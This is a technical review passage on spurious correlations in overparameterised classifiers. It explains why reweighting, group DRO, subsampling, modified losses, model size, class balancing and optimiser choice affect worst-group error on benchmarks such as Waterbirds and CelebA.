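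To find out what causes this, Sagawa and colleagues simulated data with 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The core features were much noisier than the spurious ones. Worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. Large models had the lowest worst-group error when the team replaced the spurious features with pure noise, made the groups equal in size, or made the spurious features noisy enough compared with the core ones. The harm from a larger model therefore depended on having both a large majority and spurious features that were less noisy than the core features.

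### Counting the examples left to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues explain both conditions by arguing that overparameterised models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 training pictures but not in another 50. Suppose also that the model can always identify the background correctly, but the bird's shape is blurry and points to the wrong class in 16% of pictures from every group.

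A model that relies on the background has to memorise the 50 minority pictures. A model that relies on shape has to memorise every picture whose shape is misleading, about 160 in all. Cutting the majority to 50 pictures reverses the order:

| Training pictures | Left to memorise when relying on background | Left to memorise when relying on shape |
|---|---|---|
| 950 majority, 50 minority | 50 | about 160 |
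| 50 majority, 50 minority | 50 | about 16 |

On new pictures, the background rule misclassifies all of the minority and none of the majority, while the shape rule has a 16% error rate in every group. If the test set has the same proportions as the original training set, the background rule has the lower average error, at 5% compared with 16%, despite failing on every minority picture. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data from the same source.

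Favouring short weight vectors also favours less memorisation. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analyse, each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the model can memorise an example as in benign overfitting, by adding a multiple of that example's noise to the weights. Each memorised example lengthens the weight vector, so the shortest perfect fit tends to use whichever of the core and spurious features leaves less to memorise.

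The count is only a rough guide to length, because the noise features must also make up the shortfall on examples that the main feature classifies correctly but with a margin below the required 1. If producing an output of 1 from the noise features adds one unit of squared length, the shortest fit based on background needs about 190 units and the shortest based on shape about 460. With 50 majority pictures, the background fit needs 100 units and the shape fit about 46. Both rankings match those from the simple count.

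A model without noise features cannot memorise anything, so it makes some training errors. Reweighting gives the 50 minority pictures the same total weight as the 950 others. The background rule then has a weighted training error of 50%, compared with 16% for the shape rule, so a small reweighted model relies on shape.

Sagawa and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem that also covers models using both features. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability if the majority is at least 2,000 times as large as the minority, the spurious feature has little noise and the core feature has a lot. At the same imbalance, a reweighted model has a worst-group error below 1/4 if there are no noise features, the spurious feature is noiseless and data is unlimited. The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, and therefore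 at least 200,000 majority ones. It proves the effect can be severe under extreme imbalance, and the simulations show it also occurs when the majority is only nine times as large.

The explanation may not cover every dataset. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a core feature could be accurate but too complicated for training to favour, even if relying on it would leave few examples to memorise.

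### Throwing away most of the majority

Given this count, one possible remedy is to discard majority examples until all groups are equal in size, which is called subsampling. For CelebA, this leaves 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small reweighted network, which used all the pictures, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3% respectively. With subsampling, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data.

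This improvement comes with more errors on the majority. A large network with ordinary training had an average error of 4.6% on CelebA, and subsampling more than doubled that. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using a very large model and using all the data, since both reduce average error but their lowest worst-group errors came from using only one.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling to balance the groups can lower the worst-group error of a max-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. A larger majority group contains more extreme examples, and the max-margin boundary depends on the examples nearest to it.

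### Why reweighting stops working

Reweighting and subsampling both make the groups count equally, but they affect perfect fits differently. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this by treating a weight of 3 as three copies of the same example. The max-margin classifier depends on how far the training points are from the boundary, and extra copies don't change those distances, so every set of positive weights leads to the same classifier. Subsampling can change the classifier because it removes points.

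The form of the loss shows how the weights lose their effect during training. In CelebA, reweighting makes each blond man count about 52 times as much as each woman who isn't blond. With the exponential loss, a weight of 52 is equivalent to a shift in $m$, the output times the label:

$$52\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-3.95)}.$$

The weighted example affects the classifier as much as an unweighted one whose $m$ is 3.95 lower. That difference matters when $m$ is around 5 but hardly at all when $m$ is in the thousands. For linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, $m$ grows only logarithmically, so the weights can influence the classifier's direction for a long time before the limit applies.

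Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) has a similar problem. It minimises the training loss of the group with the highest loss, in practice by giving more weight to groups with high loss. But a model that fits every example has almost no loss in any group, so changing the weights has little effect. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that group DRO failed for this reason on overparameterised networks. With early stopping or stronger weight decay than usual, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

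Strong regularisation works by preventing a perfect fit. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues increased weight decay on CelebA from 0.0001 to 0.1, and even large networks then no longer fitted all the training pictures. This lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error. It didn't help models trained without reweighting. Among the strongly regularised, reweighted models, a small one still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, whereas larger models did better on Waterbirds.

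### Losses that keep the weights relevant

Wang and colleagues show that a perfect fit can respond to weights if the loss has a slower tail. Their loss falls like $1/m^\alpha$ for large $m$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha = 1$, gradient descent on a linear model ends in the direction that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{v_i}{m_i},$$

among all directions of unit length that classify every training example correctly. Here $v_i$ is the weight on the loss for example $i$, and $m_i$ is its margin.

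For inputs that are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, the optimal margin is proportional to the cube root of the weight, so an example with a weight of 1,000 gets about ten times the margin of one with a weight of 1. If one class has ten times as many examples as the other, each example in the small class needs ten times the influence of one in the large class for the two classes to contribute equally, which takes a weight of 1,000 rather than 10. The theorem in the paper likewise requires weights close to the cube of the imbalance.

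Wang and colleagues prove that, with such weights, the error on a balanced test set can tend to zero in a setting where the max-margin classifier always has an error of at least 1/8. The theorem concerns rare classes rather than spurious features, and it requires the number of features to far exceed the cube of the number of examples.

They also tested the loss on neural networks trained well past a perfect fit. One dataset had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was a small sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 pictures. With the usual classification loss, reweighting had little effect. The slower loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over the usual loss with reweighting. These accuracies are averages over balanced test sets, so they don't measure how well the network does on its worst group. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses.

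The loss in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) changes the required margins more directly. It multiplies the network's outputs by a factor that depends on the class or group. If the factor is 0.5 for the minority and 1 for the majority, a minority example needs an output twice as large to reach the same loss. For linear models, the paper proves that training with these factors leads to a classifier with larger margins for the minority. The multiplier still matters when the outputs are huge, whereas a weight only shifts $m$ by a constant.

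In terms of the memorisation count, requiring a larger margin makes each minority example harder to memorise, so relying on the core feature can become the easier way to fit the data, without discarding any of it. With either this loss or the slower loss, a perfect fit need not mean high error on the minority, but both require knowing which examples belong to it.

### When every learnable perfect fit uses the spurious feature

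The results on reweighting leave open whether a better algorithm could always find a perfect fit that ignores the spurious feature. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that in some settings no algorithm can find such a fit, even though one exists.

A model might learn to diagnose a disease from scans taken at two hospitals. Each scan contains a core feature that tracks the diagnosis equally well at every hospital, a spurious feature whose strength depends on the hospital, and a lot of noise. The spurious feature might have a strength of 1 at the first hospital, 0.5 at the second, and anything from −1 to 1 at a new one. A negative strength means the feature points to the wrong diagnosis. Wald and colleagues measure the robust error, which is the highest error over all strengths from −1 to 1.

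The data contain enough information to remove the spurious feature:

1. Multiply each scan by its label, +1 or −1, and average the results for each hospital. Apart from noise, the first average is the core direction plus the spurious direction, and the second is the core direction plus half the spurious direction.
2. Double the second average and subtract the first. The spurious parts cancel and leave the core direction.
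3. Use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. It can predict well at any hospital, because the noise in a new scan is almost perpendicular to the noise in the weights.

But this classifier misclassifies the first hospital's training scans. Subtracting the first average puts a negative copy of each scan's noise into the weights. In high dimensions, this copy outweighs the core feature on that scan and pushes the output towards the wrong diagnosis. To fit those scans, a classifier has to give them enough positive weight, which also brings back the spurious feature.

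Wald and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for suitable feature strengths and a high enough dimension. If an algorithm separates the training data by any fixed positive margin, its robust error is at least 1/2 with 99% probability, even if it knows which hospital each scan came from. In the same setting, a procedure that doesn't fit the data perfectly achieves a robust error below any chosen target, also with 99% probability. It averages half of each hospital's data as above, then uses the other half to choose how to combine the two averages.

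In this setting, a classifier along the true core direction would also fit all the training data. But the dimension is so high that the sample doesn't determine that direction precisely enough to distinguish it from other perfect fits. This is similar to benign misfitting, where the best learnable combination of the training inputs has to fit the labels badly.

The theorem proves only that linear classifiers that fit their training data perfectly rely on spurious features in some settings. It applies even when the hospitals have equal amounts of data, although the spurious feature may then have to be much stronger than the core one. Wald and colleagues expect a similar result for nonlinear models but don't prove one.

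Their experiments agree with the theory. In simulations with 800 examples from one source and 100 from another, they compared ordinary training with five methods designed to ignore spurious features, including group DRO. The five methods did better in low dimensions, but their robust accuracy approached that of ordinary training as the dimension grew and the methods began to fit all the training data.

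They also trained linear classifiers on random features of Waterbirds with a penalty for unequal false-negative rates on the two backgrounds. The penalty narrowed the gap in test error rates for models with fewer than about 1,000 features, but not for larger models, which had enough features to fit the training data. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average at every size.

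### Larger models without reweighting

Increasing a model's size doesn't always raise error for minority groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image classifiers and the language model BERT, and trained them in the ordinary way on data with spurious correlations. Worst-group error stayed about the same or fell as the models grew. Among networks pretrained on other data, larger ones did consistently better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Replacing a pretrained 18-layer ResNet with a 152-layer one reduced worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%. Networks trained from scratch didn't improve with size.

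This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that ordinary training gave a high worst-group error at every model size. The large increases in error with size came from reweighted training, where the weights help a small network but have no effect on a large one. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when the training data has no group labels, and group DRO when it does.

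Pretraining could help because it gives the network good core features before it is trained on the biased data. If those features are less noisy, a network that relies on them has fewer examples to memorise. This would fit the count above, but Pham and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### Pretrained models and balanced classes

In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), LaBonte, Hill and colleagues found that the effect of a pretrained model's size also depends on how developers balance the data. They balanced the classes, such as blond and not blond, which doesn't require knowing the groups within each class. They then trained models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights for longer than usual, so that most could fit the training data.

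With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. It improved by up to 12 percentage points for models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points for those that didn't. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept rising well past the interpolation threshold. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it fell slightly after the threshold. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse.

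The method of balancing matters because classes can contain groups of very different sizes:

- **Repeating or upweighting the smaller class.** On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose early in training and then collapsed to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the smallest group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because training repeated those few examples so often.
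- **Discarding examples from the larger class.** This avoided the collapse on CelebA, where the larger class has similar numbers of men and women. On Waterbirds, it removed more than two thirds of the landbirds, leaving only about 56 of the 184 on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.
- **Doing some of each.** Discarding part of the larger class and then sampling the smaller one more often gave the best results on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA, discarding alone was still better.

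Upweighting therefore did worse in these networks than the max-margin theory suggests. In that theory, example weights eventually have no effect when a model fits its training data perfectly, but here heavy weights on a few examples seem to have done harm during training. Early stopping reduced the harm.

### How much balancing the groups achieves

When developers know the groups and choose the stopping time carefully, reweighting can do nearly as well as more complicated methods. Idrissi and colleagues compared several methods on four benchmarks, starting from pretrained networks. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. These are some of the resulting worst-group accuracies on test data:

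| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Reweighting did almost as well as subsampling here, but the models may not have fit their training data perfectly, because Idrissi and colleagues tuned early stopping along with other settings. In their small linear example with 1,200 noise features, reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right time. They recommend trying subsampling first because it is fast and less sensitive to regularisation and training length.

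Ordinary training also does much better in this table than in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, where it got over half of the worst group in CelebA wrong. Much of the difference may come from how the models were selected. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the four averages in the table fell by 10 to 17 percentage points. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including those that train without group labels.

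Some of these choices may not require group labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that choosing by worst-class accuracy led to the same balancing method as choosing by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

None of these benchmarks measures social harm. Mistaking a waterbird for a landbird or mislabelling a celebrity's hair has no social consequences. CivilComments is closer to a real application, because its groups depend on whether a comment mentions characteristics such as gender, race or religion. But its accuracy figures don't measure what happens to people when a website hides their comments or leaves abuse online. Group errors could matter in medicine. In an example from Pham and colleagues, models for detecting a collapsed lung had learned to rely on chest drains, which treat the condition, so they did badly on patients who had not yet been treated. Estimating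 the harm would require knowing how doctors used the predictions and what happened to those patients.

### The optimiser and the features a network learns

The choice of optimiser can also affect the worst group. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared Adam with SGD on the same four benchmarks, again selecting models by worst-group accuracy on a validation set:

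| Optimiser | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 72.0% | 67.6% | 54.4% | 43.7% |
| Adam | 73.4% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 69.6% |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. They are large on the two language datasets, but Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one step size for SGD and two for Adam there, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

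One explanation for Adam's advantage is that it takes more even steps. Gradient descent learns a feature with a large slope much faster than one with a small slope, and simple spurious features often have large slopes. With Adam, weaker features can also grow. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on artificial data, gradient descent provably ends up using only one of two useful features, while sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses both. The proof assumes unlimited data, so it concerns which features a network learns, not which perfect fit it reaches.

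A network may also learn a core feature without relying on it. In one experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained ResNets on images with a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or a truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it in 95% of training images. On test images from the worst group, the network trained with SGD was right only 0.8% of the time and the one trained with Adam 14.2% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on a small set with equal-sized groups raised these accuracies to 71.0% and 84.7%. Both networks had therefore already learned a lot about the vehicles, and most of their errors in the worst group came from how the last layer combined the features.
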